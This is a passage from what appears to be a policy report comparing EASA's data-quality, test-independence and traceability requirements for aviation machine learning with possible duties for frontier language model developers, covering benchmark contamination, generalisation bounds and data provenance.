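The MLEAP team found more than 80 methods in the literature, selected about 20 and tested them first on simple practice data. It then tested the more promising ones on three aviation applications. The first was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which neural networks compress large tables of recommended manoeuvres. The second detected dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and the third transcribed air traffic controllers' speech.

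One method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Engineers can plot each example by its position along the first two or three of these directions. EASA expects complete data to spread evenly across the plot, so a cluster or an empty area is a reason to look closer. The team knew in advance that its data were complete, because the tables define the whole ACAS Xu domain. The plot still showed regular patterns, with many more points for the sharper turns, so an uneven plot is weak evidence that anything is missing.

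In the damage application, engineers had enlarged the data set with altered copies of existing photographs. The points on the plot became denser, which the team interpreted as better completeness, but they covered a smaller area, which it interpreted as worse representativeness. The team also recorded which neurons each image activated. The altered copies did not change the overall pattern, and the team concluded that the model had learned nothing from them. An applicant who submitted only the first plot could have claimed better completeness, even though the added images had no visible effect on the model.

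Entropy analysis measures how varied or unpredictable the content of each example is. A photograph with many shades and details has higher entropy than one of a plain grey wing panel. Large differences between categories may mean that some need more examples. The team considered this a useful but coarse first look, since a category may have high entropy simply because it is harder. After the engineers added altered copies of the examples, the increase in entropy ranged from negligible for some kinds of damage to too large to be useful for others.

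The team also ran the photographs through Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for mislabelled, unusual and duplicate data. Among 3,659 training photographs of dents, it flagged 284 as blurry and 143 as near duplicates. A bigger problem was that there were only 28 training photographs of lightning strikes, and three in the test set. Even if a model got all three right, its true error rate could be above 60%. To show with 95% confidence that it met the project's target of 95% accuracy, a model would need to be tested on at least 59 photographs and make no mistakes.

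Speech was harder to assess. Sample similarity methods turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar recordings. The embeddings are then used to find gaps in a data set or compare it with another. The team tried four kinds of speech embedding and found that none captured meaning. With these embeddings, the methods might show whether the data contain enough different voices, but not whether they cover all the instructions a controller might give. The team did not apply the methods to the aviation recordings.

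*MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concluded that all the methods give "fuzzy" information and require rigorous expert analysis, and that no single method is enough for a particular problem. The slides add that each combination of task and data set needs its own method. EASA had already adopted this view in its concept paper, which says that assessment must be done case by case and usually takes extensive expert work. In September 2026, its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities still offered questions about how applicants made their data representative and set no numerical standard.

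Expert judgement is workable in aviation because each component has a defined task, but judging a frontier model's data would require experts in nearly every field. According to the MLEAP Consortium, existing methods cover classification reasonably well but transcription much less. A chatbot is even further from classification because it can produce any text, so the methods probably cover it less well still.

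### Rare cases and correct proportions

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose one landing in a thousand takes place in conditions that confuse a runway detector. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain only ten examples, too few to learn from. Engineers might raise the number to 300, which improves coverage but makes the condition thirty times as common as in reality.

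That also distorts the overall test result. If the detector fails on 20% of the difficult landings and 1% of the others, its true error rate is about 1.02%, but a test set with the extra examples would give 1.57%. Engineers can correct this by giving each difficult image less weight, much as pollsters do when their sample contains too many older people. The MLEAP Consortium describes how researchers used earlier household surveys to reweight COVID-19 surveys in Africa.

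The correction works only if someone knows the true proportions, and the consortium considers this the basic obstacle. Measuring completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing the full range and distribution of conditions in which the model will operate. Airlines have flight records, but the developer of a new general-purpose model has only the records from its earlier products.

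### The same calculation for a language model

The cell method gives absurd numbers when applied directly to text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. The largest known training sets contain about 10^13 tokens, so even if every token began a different ten-token passage, the data would contain at most one in 10^37 of those prompts. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^20 made sense, there would still be 10^17 sensible prompts for every token of training data.

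Language models do not need an example of every prompt. They learn grammar, facts and methods of reasoning that apply to many prompts, and they routinely answer questions that nobody has written down before. Aviation engineers rely on generalisation too. EASA divides the domain by distance and brightness, not by the value of every pixel, because it expects a detector to treat similar views alike.

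A fairer version would therefore use broader cells. Suppose a developer sorted its data into 100 languages, 1,000 subjects, 50 kinds of task and ten time periods. That makes 50 million cells, and 10^13 tokens would put an average of 200,000 in each. However, the tokens would be spread very unevenly. A language with 0.001% of the data would have 100 million tokens across half a million cells, or about 200 tokens per cell, which is less than a page.

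How much this matters depends on what the model has to learn. A model can apply a method of solving equations learned from English text in a language with little training text, but it can name a town's mayor only if that fact appears somewhere in its training data or it can look it up. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents relevant to thousands of factual questions. BLOOM, an openly available model from 2022, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Newer models can answer far more factual questions, but they still need the facts to be in their training data or available to look up.

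Counting data by broad category can reveal where a model is likely to lack knowledge, but it cannot show that the model is competent. A category such as "medicine in French" contains many different questions, and success with some does not guarantee success with the rest. A high count is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a runway detector, but a count near zero suggests a gap in either.

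### Why developers depart from real use

EASA wants the training, validation and test sets all to be representative. Frontier developers deliberately train on data whose distribution differs from that of real use. If most users ask for help with emails, a model trained mostly on emails would still be a poor assistant, even for emails.

Quality filtering is one such departure. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise web pages resembling books, Wikipedia and other selected text, and used it to decide which pages to keep. The technique is close to EASA's distribution discriminator, but OpenAI compared pages with text it wanted the model to learn from, not with text that users would send.

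Developers also change the proportions of what remains. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives the final mixture as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta used a classifier to identify types of content over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, and reduced their share. It chose the proportions to teach the model as much as possible, even though few users would devote a quarter of their requests to mathematics.

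Some data also enter training more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same data up to four times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text, but further repetition helped less and less. Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described a test of this in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopaedia text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions.

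A count of training tokens is ambiguous when developers repeat or rewrite text. A developer might have one billion tokens of human-written text in some language, train the model on them four times, and add six billion tokens of rewritten versions. It could then report ten billion training tokens in that language, although all of them came from the original one billion.

Matching the proportions of real use is therefore the wrong goal for pre-training data. Requiring this still makes sense for test data when someone has written down what the use is.

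### Effects of the data mixture

The mixture strongly affects what a model can do, but the effect is hard to predict from the percentages. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a 280-million-parameter model to choose the mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. The new mixture raised the larger model's average accuracy on test tasks by 6.5 percentage points compared with the data set's default proportions. The larger model also got better at predicting text from every source, including those whose share the method had reduced.

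In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 very small models on different data mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would work best for a larger model. General web text correlated more strongly with good performance than Wikipedia did, despite Wikipedia's reputation for quality. Different kinds of data also interacted in unexpected ways. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) found that adding computer code to the training data improved scores on reasoning tasks in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms.

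These models were small by current standards, but the findings are evidence against a rule that sets minimum shares. Requiring 5% medical text might make a model worse at medicine if the added text displaced something more useful. The same research makes disclosure more practical, because a developer that chooses its mixture through experiments has a record of the alternatives and how they performed.

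### Languages, groups and dates with poor coverage

Gaps between languages are among the easiest to measure. To test its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into 14 languages. The model answered about 92% of the questions correctly in English, 85% in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Since the questions were the same, the 17-point gap between English and Yoruba comes mostly from language rather than knowledge of the subjects.

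Counts of how much text a dataset has in each language can be misleading when text is labelled with the wrong language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) asked speakers to check samples from 205 collections of web text in different languages. At least 15 contained no usable text. Software had labelled the pages, and it makes more mistakes with languages that have little text to learn from. Coverage reports are therefore least reliable for the languages with the least text.

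Filtering can unintentionally remove particular groups from the data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of English web pages whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White American English. It also disproportionately removed pages that mention gay and lesbian people. Someone who inspected only the final data set would see that such text was rare but would not know that the filter had contributed to this.

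Whether data are representative also depends on their dates. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on different versions of the same collections. Models performed worse when the test material came from a different period from the training data, and further training on the task did not fully fix this. A stated cut-off date doesn't show how well the data cover each period. People keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before the cut-off are usually underrepresented.

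A regulator could refer to existing measures for some of these problems instead of inventing its own. The MLEAP Consortium describes a framework from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that compares the demographic make-up of training data with that of the people the system will serve, and then compares error rates between groups. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the European standards body ETSI has published 18 metrics for data quality, and that tests on real data sets found privacy risks and gender bias.

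### What a developer could report

A rule could require frontier developers to declare their data mixture and to report coverage, without setting a threshold for either. The table lists the main contents of such a report.

| Part of the report | What the developer states | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Share of each kind of data at each stage of training, the number of repetitions, and the synthetic share | Compare the figures with the settings and logs of the training run |
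| Language | Original tokens in each language before and after filtering, with test scores in that language | Have fluent readers review a random sample |
| Domain | Original tokens in each subject, with the definition of each category and related test scores | Have specialists classify a random sample again |
| Date | Original tokens by year of writing, and the share without a reliable date | Compare sampled documents with their sources |
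| Group | Share of text that each filter removes, by dialect and by groups mentioned | Run the filters again on a sample |

The declaration should cover post-training as well as pre-training data and give a separate figure for synthetic text. Otherwise, a developer could improve its apparent coverage of Yoruba by machine-translating English pages, without adding anything that Yoruba speakers wrote.

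Most of this work is feasible at the scale of frontier training. Meta had to classify its web data by subject to adjust the proportions, and developers that filter by quality or language run similar software over the whole collection. An inspector would need to check only samples. If 90% of the documents labelled as Yoruba really are in Yoruba, a random sample of 400 will normally give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true figure, whether the full collection has a million documents or a billion.

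The report should lead to further duties only where the developer claims that the model is suitable for a particular use. Aviation applicants set their own data quality requirements and have to defend them. A similar rule could apply when a developer lists a language as supported or promotes a model for medical questions. The developer would state the coverage and test performance it considers adequate for that use, explain why, and show that the model meets both. After release, it would compare the report with actual use. If a supported language makes up 0.01% of the original training text but 2% of requests, and the model scores 15 points lower in it than in English, the developer would have to improve the model, warn users or stop listing the language as supported.

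## Independent test data and guarantees about unseen inputs

Showing what a model learned requires testing it on examples that played no part in its development, even when there is evidence that the training data cover the domain. EASA's objective DM-06 requires the training, validation and test sets to meet the independence requirement that the applicant has set for itself. For safety-related applications, the anticipated means of compliance DM-07-5 does not allow the test set to share any data points with the other two sets.

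The rule exists because a large network can memorise its training data. A runway detector that had stored the right answer for every training image would score perfectly on those images but might still miss the runway during the next landing.

Test data can share no files with the training data and still not be independent of it. Suppose engineers film a landing and put the odd-numbered frames in the training set and the even-numbered ones in the test set. No frame is in both sets, but every test image has a near copy in the training set. EASA's definition of independence therefore also calls for "a certain level of statistical independence", which engineers could achieve by assigning whole flights or whole airports to one set. EASA prefers test data from real operations, with synthetic data for conditions such as the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models,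 such as a network that replaces a large table, because a high-fidelity model can supply the test data.

### Why a test set wears out

A test set can overstate a network's accuracy even if nobody trains on it, because engineers may use it to choose the network. If they test 1,000 candidate networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 1,000 images, luck will typically move each score by about one percentage point. If the networks make their mistakes independently, the highest score will be about 93%. Engineers who choose the network with that score and report it overstate the network's accuracy by about three points.

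Something similar happens more slowly when engineers test one model, study its mistakes, adjust the training and test again. Each round brings a little information about the test images into the design, so EASA may expect a new test set afterwards.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a separate quality or certification team hold the final test data, which they call the certification set, and that the developers never see it. The applicant would keep every version of the set on record and confirm that no example from it was used in development. Durand and colleagues argue that a regulator needs only this set and the finished model to check performance, however the developers built it.

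Reusing test data may do less damage in practice than in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for a photograph-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that years of reuse explained little of the drop. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because a small, unintended change in how people chose the photographs lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

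### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Objective LM-04 has the applicant provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" before training. EASA starts from the generalisation gap, the difference between the error in development and the error in operation:

G(f, D_train) = |E_out(f, m) − E_in(f, D_train, m)|

Here f is the trained model and D_train is the training set, which engineers have drawn from the input space χ. The error metric m might be the share of images in which the detector misses the runway. E_in is the error on the training set, and E_out is the expected error in operation. A bound then has this form:

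P(G(f, D_train) < ε) > 1 − δ

The tolerance ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. P is the probability over all training sets of the same size that engineers might have drawn from χ. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, fewer than one in twenty such training sets would produce a model whose operational error differs from its training error by three percentage points or more.

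EASA prints one classical bound of this kind, which rests on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis from 1971:

G(f̂, D_train) < √[(d_vc · log(2|D_train| / d_vc) + log(1/δ)) / |D_train|]

Here f̂ is the model that training selects, |D_train| is the number of training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. The VC dimension, d_vc, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the family can separate into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate the three corners of a triangle in every possible way but cannot do this for any four points. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more flexible family.

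Under objective LM-14, the applicant later checks the bound against the test set. If the applicant promised a gap of less than three percentage points between training error and error on unseen data, a training error of 2% and a test error of 4% would be consistent with that promise. With the same training error, a test error of 9% on a large test set would refute it, and the applicant would have to find the faulty assumption.

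### The same guarantee from two directions

For a family of networks with a VC dimension of one million and a training set of one million images, the logarithm in the bound becomes log 2, the term with δ almost vanishes, and the gap is below √0.69, or 0.83. A detector that was wrong on 2% of its training images could be wrong on 85% of images in service without breaking the guarantee, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. To bring the gap below five percentage points, engineers would need about 3,550 examples for each unit of VC dimension, or more than three billion labelled images for this modest network.

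EASA notes that generalization bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, and for now it points applicants to bounds that use held-out test data and do not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error on n independent test cases differs from the true error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136, so a measured error of 3% means a true error between about 1.6% and 4.4%.

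This calculation does not depend on the size of the model. Ten thousand test cases are as informative about a network with a trillion weights as about one with a thousand, which makes held-out testing attractive for frontier models. But this holds only if the cases are independent, were not used to develop the model, and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Ten thousand cases drawn only from clear days would not show how the model performs in fog.

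EASA's *MLEAP* project tested several generalisation bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights even gave better values for models that generalised worse. *MLEAP* recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis, because the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality.

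### Testing for very rare failures

Besides average accuracy, a regulator may want evidence that a particular failure almost never happens, which can require a very large number of tests. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

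Durand and colleagues give illustrative failure limits for several functions of an aircraft, from which the number of trials follows.

| Failure | Permitted probability per approach | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Wrong latitude | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| Wrong pitch angle | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

An aircraft making ten approaches a day would need eight years to complete the 30,000 approaches in the first row, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000. No flight test programme could complete the number in the third row, and aviation does not try to reach such figures by testing one learned component. In the design that Durand and colleagues describe, conventional software monitors the runway detector and the detector does not operate the controls, so the detector needs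 to meet only the first limit. They also propose to estimate its failure rate in simulation, with a method that tests the conditions most likely to cause failures more often and then corrects the estimate for that oversampling. This takes far fewer trials, but it requires a list of measurable conditions and a simulator that engineers have validated in flight.

Running enough trials is easier for a chatbot. A developer could run three million prompts to look for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. A person or a program then has to judge all three million answers, and if an automated judge misses the failure, a model that has it will pass. The prompts would also have to resemble real use, and even a model that passed all three million could fail every time an attacker used the right wording.

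### Models trained without labels

EASA limits unsupervised learning to level D instead of level C partly because bounds are harder to prove for it. With labelled data, an engineer can count wrong answers in the training set and compare the count with later results. An algorithm that sorts unlabelled engine readings into groups has no right answers to check against, so it is unclear what its training error would be. EASA therefore has the applicant label the test set, even though the training data have no labels.

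The demands on level D software are light. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) shows that a neural network can meet even the existing software standard at this level, because the standard's requirement to trace detailed design does not apply there. EASA's formal proposal keeps some limit on criticality. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems".

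EASA's reasoning for limiting systems that learn from unlabelled data to minor roles applies only partly to frontier models, which also learn mostly from such data. Pre-training does have a right answer at every step, the next token in the text, so a developer can compare the model's error on training text with its error on new text. But a model may predict medical writing extremely well and still give a dangerous answer to a patient, so a guarantee about its prediction error does not guarantee that its answers are safe. EASA's remedy still applies. If training supplies no measure of the behaviour that matters, the developer has to build a labelled test that measures it.

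### Bounds for language models

Researchers have nevertheless proved bounds for language models, mostly by compressing them. At most 2^C models can be described in exactly C bits. Suppose the error on each document is between 0 and 1, and the n training documents are independent. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all these models at once then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected error on new documents from the same distribution exceeds its average training error by at most √[(C · log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

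For a model with a billion 16-bit weights and a training set of a billion documents, the formula gives a gap of 2.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless, or "vacuous". If the developer could describe the model in 100 million bits, the gap would fall to 0.19.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues restricted training to make models highly compressible and obtained the first bounds for pre-trained language models that were better than random guessing. Later that year, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi and others treated single tokens as the data points and extended the result to a model with 70 billion weights.

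This is real progress on explaining why large models generalise at all, but it is of little use to regulators so far, because "non-vacuous" is a low standard. The guarantee also applies only to the compressed model, and covers only predicting text like the training text.

### Benchmark contamination

Held-out tests are therefore the main evidence about how a frontier model handles unseen inputs, and their value depends on the questions being unseen. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with reference answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines contamination as the benchmark itself appearing in the training material, and notes that training sets are often so large that developers cannot be sure what is in them. Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*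 (2026) explains that people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derived data sets, and the next large collection of web pages includes the copies.

Measured contamination rates vary because researchers measure different things. A 2023 estimate for Meta's Llama 2 was that significant contamination affected over 16% of the MMLU exam. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a well-known set of mathematics problems. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, but none from a set published after the model's release.

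*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could read a description of a software fault and name the file that needed repair without seeing the code. The best model succeeded in up to 76% of cases from a popular benchmark, compared with at most 53% for projects outside it. Some of that gap may come from general familiarity with famous projects, so it is weaker evidence of training on the benchmark than a model reciting its questions word for word.

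Benchmark contamination is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have only been pre-trained, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Researchers who build on an open base model can therefore inherit contamination they did not cause.

Contamination does not always inflate scores by much. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of a public benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did almost as well on them as on the old ones. Those models had probably seen some of the old questions and could solve such problems anyway, which nobody could have known without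 the new questions.

### Detecting overlap

A developer can check for contamination directly by searching its training data for passages that match test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020 and tried to remove the matches, but a fault in its filter left some in the data. The company judged retraining the model too expensive and reported results on the unaffected questions separately.

Searching training data for the wording of test questions misses paraphrases. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. Its scores were comparable to those of GPT-4, then the leading model, and the usual overlap check did not detect the reworded questions. Translating a question can also hide it from the check. Splitting alternate video frames between training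 and test sets creates a similar problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Outsiders who cannot see the training data have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can give it part of a benchmark question to complete, as Wu and colleagues did, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one. A model that was trained on the benchmark but does not reproduce it may pass both checks. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even a short period of reinforcement learning could hide the traces that most detection methods rely on.

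*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes two ways benchmark authors can prepare for the problem. They can put a unique string of characters in every copy of the benchmark, so that developers can filter out pages that contain it and outsiders can test whether a model can reproduce it. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string. They can also write questions with several acceptable answers and pick one at random as the official answer. With two equally good answers, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should match the official answer about half the time. A model that matches 80% of the official answers on a large set was almost certainly trained on them.

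### Private test sets

A secret set of test questions avoids many of these problems and is close to the certification set in aviation. But the questions are hard to keep secret, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives all of them the first time an outsider tests the model. A contract can forbid the company to keep or study the questions, but the outsider usually cannot check whether it complies.

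Funding can also weaken the separation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became widely known only after OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI held back the solutions to about 50 problems for independent checks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of ±19 percentage points, so the protected part of a private test may be too small to confirm much.

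### Declaring and checking the separation

Among aviation's data requirements, keeping test data separate from training data may be the easiest to turn into a duty for frontier developers. It does not depend on an operational design domain, it applies to models of any size, and developers can meet it without publishing their training data. But the exact aviation wording would not work. A model should learn from training data that Paris is the capital of France, and a rule against any "common data point" could make every test question about France a violation. The rule has to cover test items, meaning a question together with its answer, including reworded and translated versions.

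The duty would apply to every evaluation that a developer cites to support a claim about its model, including the dangerous-capability tests in its safety framework. The developer would name these evaluations, state what it counts as a match, and search all its training data for their test items. The search would include synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks, which can contain test items that were never on the web. For each evaluation, the developer would then publish the share of items it found and the model's score on the rest. If it could not search all the data, for instance because it started from another company's base model, it would say so and not claim that the test and training data were separate.

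For the claims that matter most to safety, an outside body would hold a test set large enough to support the margin of error the developer wants to state. The developer would record every time it ran a model on the set. After the developer changed a model in response to the results, the outside body would replace the questions, as EASA expects aviation applicants to do with their test data. Each published score would come with the number of independent questions, the margin of error and a description of the inputs the questions represent.

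An inspector can test a developer's search for test items in its training data without reading all of that data. The inspector takes a sample of the training data, secretly adds 200 test items, some copied exactly and others reworded or translated, and has the developer run its search. If the search finds 150 of them, and the planted items resemble the overlap that really occurs, then the search misses about a quarter of the overlap, and a reported overlap of 6% is more likely to be 8%. The developer would then have to improve the search or base its claim on new questions.

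## Tracing training data back to its sources

When a developer finds test questions in its training data, it needs to know which source they came from and whether other models trained on the same source. To find out, it needs a record that traces each document back to its origin. Traceability is one of EASA's data quality requirements, and the anticipated means of compliance DM-07-4 explains how to meet it. The applicant establishes "an unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data", including all intermediate versions, and shows that each operation along the way is reproducible. EASA considers this particularly important when engineers clean or transform the data.

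If an inspector picks one image from the training set of a runway detector, the engineers should be able to name the flight and the original camera file, list their edits to the image, such as cropping, and get an identical result by rerunning the same versions of their tools. Durand and colleagues make such checks easier by storing a hash of every image and label. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one pixel does. They also recommend logging every change to a data set as an engineering change order, the form manufacturers use when they alter a part.

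Applicants often do not control the whole data chain. For data from a supplier or an open-source collection, EASA lets the applicant name a later stage as the origin if it explains how others managed the data up to that point. A company that buys weather records from a meteorological office could start its trace at the files it received and describe how the office collected and corrected the measurements. EASA does not specify how detailed the explanation has to be, which would matter a great deal for a frontier model because most of its pre-training data come from outside the company.

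### Sources, training runs and outputs

People use "traceability" for three different things. Source tracing identifies where a data set's contents came from. Run tracing establishes which data a particular training run used, in what order and with what settings. Output attribution identifies the training examples responsible for something the model did. A developer with perfect records of its sources and training runs may still not know why its model gave a certain answer.

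DM-07-4 covers tracing data to its sources, and EASA covers tracing training runs under other headings. Objective CM-01 requires version control and archived copies for the data sets and the tools that transformed them. For models that learn from labelled data, LM-07-SL also requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. Durand and colleagues list what an engineer needs to repeat a run: the data and labels, the model's design and settings, its initial weights, the hardware and software versions, the logs, and the seeds. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Their software adds random blur, fog and rain to the images during training, so nobody could reconstruct the exact images used to train the network without the seeds.

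None of EASA's data and learning objectives requires output attribution. The closest is LM-11, under which the applicant studies how much the resulting model varies when the training data changes. That analysis concerns the stability of training as a whole and does not explain individual outputs.

Durand and colleagues would have a regulator judge the finished model on its test set, so they regard tracing the training data as good internal practice but less critical to the case for approval. This makes sense if performance on the test set is all that matters. Records of where the data came from become more valuable when someone later discovers a fault in it. If a labelling company learns that an employee spent a month marking taxiways as runways, the manufacturer has to find that employee's images and every detector trained on them. Retesting the detectors might not expose the fault, because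 the test set may contain few taxiways. A frontier developer would be in the same position after learning that someone had planted malicious text on a group of websites.

### One web page on its way into a model

The table shows how a bicycle mechanic's page on adjusting brakes might move through a typical pre-training pipeline. The figures are invented.

| Step | What happens to the page | Record needed |
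|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A program downloads the page | Web address, date, hash of the download, and the site's instructions to crawlers that day |
| Text extraction | Software removes menus and adverts, leaving 600 words | Version and settings of the software; hash of the text |
| Deduplication | Software finds 12 copies on other sites and keeps one of the 13 | Rule for what counts as a copy; addresses of all 13, and which one stayed |
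| Filtering | A classifier scores the text 0.83 for quality, above the threshold of 0.70 | Version of the classifier, score and threshold |
| Mixing | The developer puts the page in the category "practical guides" and uses it twice | Category, and number of repetitions at each stage of training |
| Batching | Software turns the text into about 800 tokens, joins it to other documents and feeds it to the model | Version of the tokenising software, ordering rule and seed, from which the developer can work out the training steps |

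A trace can easily go wrong at deduplication. If the software keeps a copy from a site that republishes other people's work, only the republisher's address remains on record. If the mechanic later asks the developer to remove the page, a search for the mechanic's address will find nothing, even though the text is still in the training data. The developer can avoid this by keeping the addresses of the copies it discarded.

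These records take up little space. Each fits in about 200 bytes, with about 80 for the address, 64 for two hashes, and 56 for the date, version codes, scores and counts. For a training set of 15 billion documents, the records would total 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. If ten pages were rejected for every one kept, including their records would bring the total to 33 terabytes.

A developer also needs to keep the pages, although storing them costs more than storing their records. The mechanic may later rewrite the page or close the site, which would make the original download impossible to repeat. Every later step can then be reproduced only from a saved copy. At 100 kilobytes per page, 15 billion pages take up 1.5 petabytes, 500 times as much as their records. If cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the developer would pay about $30,000 a month for the pages and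 $60 for the records. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Repeating a full training run would cost about as much as the original, and it might not give identical weights, because thousands of chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A more practical check uses checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. An inspector can start from one checkpoint, rerun a short stretch of training with the logged data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint within a small tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a similar protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

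### What open models demonstrate

Researchers have already kept and published records of this kind. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released 16 language models with up to 12 billion weights, along with 154 checkpoints for each model and tools that reconstruct the exact order of the training data. Anyone with the data could use these tools to find which text a model was trained on at a given step.

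*Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens and the pipeline that produced it. As a final check, the team trained a model, OLMo-1B, on the collection, and it performed about as well as other models of its size. Today's frontier models have larger training sets, but source records grow only in proportion to the number of documents, so scale is a weak excuse for not keeping them.

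Publishing a dataset does not establish where its contents came from. Dolma is released under the ODC-By licence, but *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) points out that this licence covers only the collection. Copyright in each document stays with its author. The paper also notes that legal complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Pythia's training runs can be traced very well, but an outsider who wants to repeat them must first find a copy of the data.

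### Licences and earlier origins

A crawler's record starts at the web address where it found a text, but the text may have come from somewhere else. The mechanic may have copied the passage about brakes from a repair manual. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data set called Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. In a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Bought and pirated copies of the same novel contain the same words and have the same effect on a model, so telling them apart requires a record of how the developer obtained the book.

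Licence labels are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 data sets from 44 widely used post-training collections. The team recorded the licence shown on each hosting site, then searched papers and repositories for the creators' own terms for the data. The sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the data sets, and the search reduced this to about 30%. The team classed 432 data sets as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Contributors often seem to have mistaken the licence on the accompanying code for the licence on the data.

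Identifying the original sources took even more work. Volunteers read roughly 500 papers to find out where the text came from, and for 7% of the data sets they could establish only that it came from undisclosed web pages. Repeated repackaging causes much of the loss of source information, because each new collection tends to cite the previous one instead of the original.

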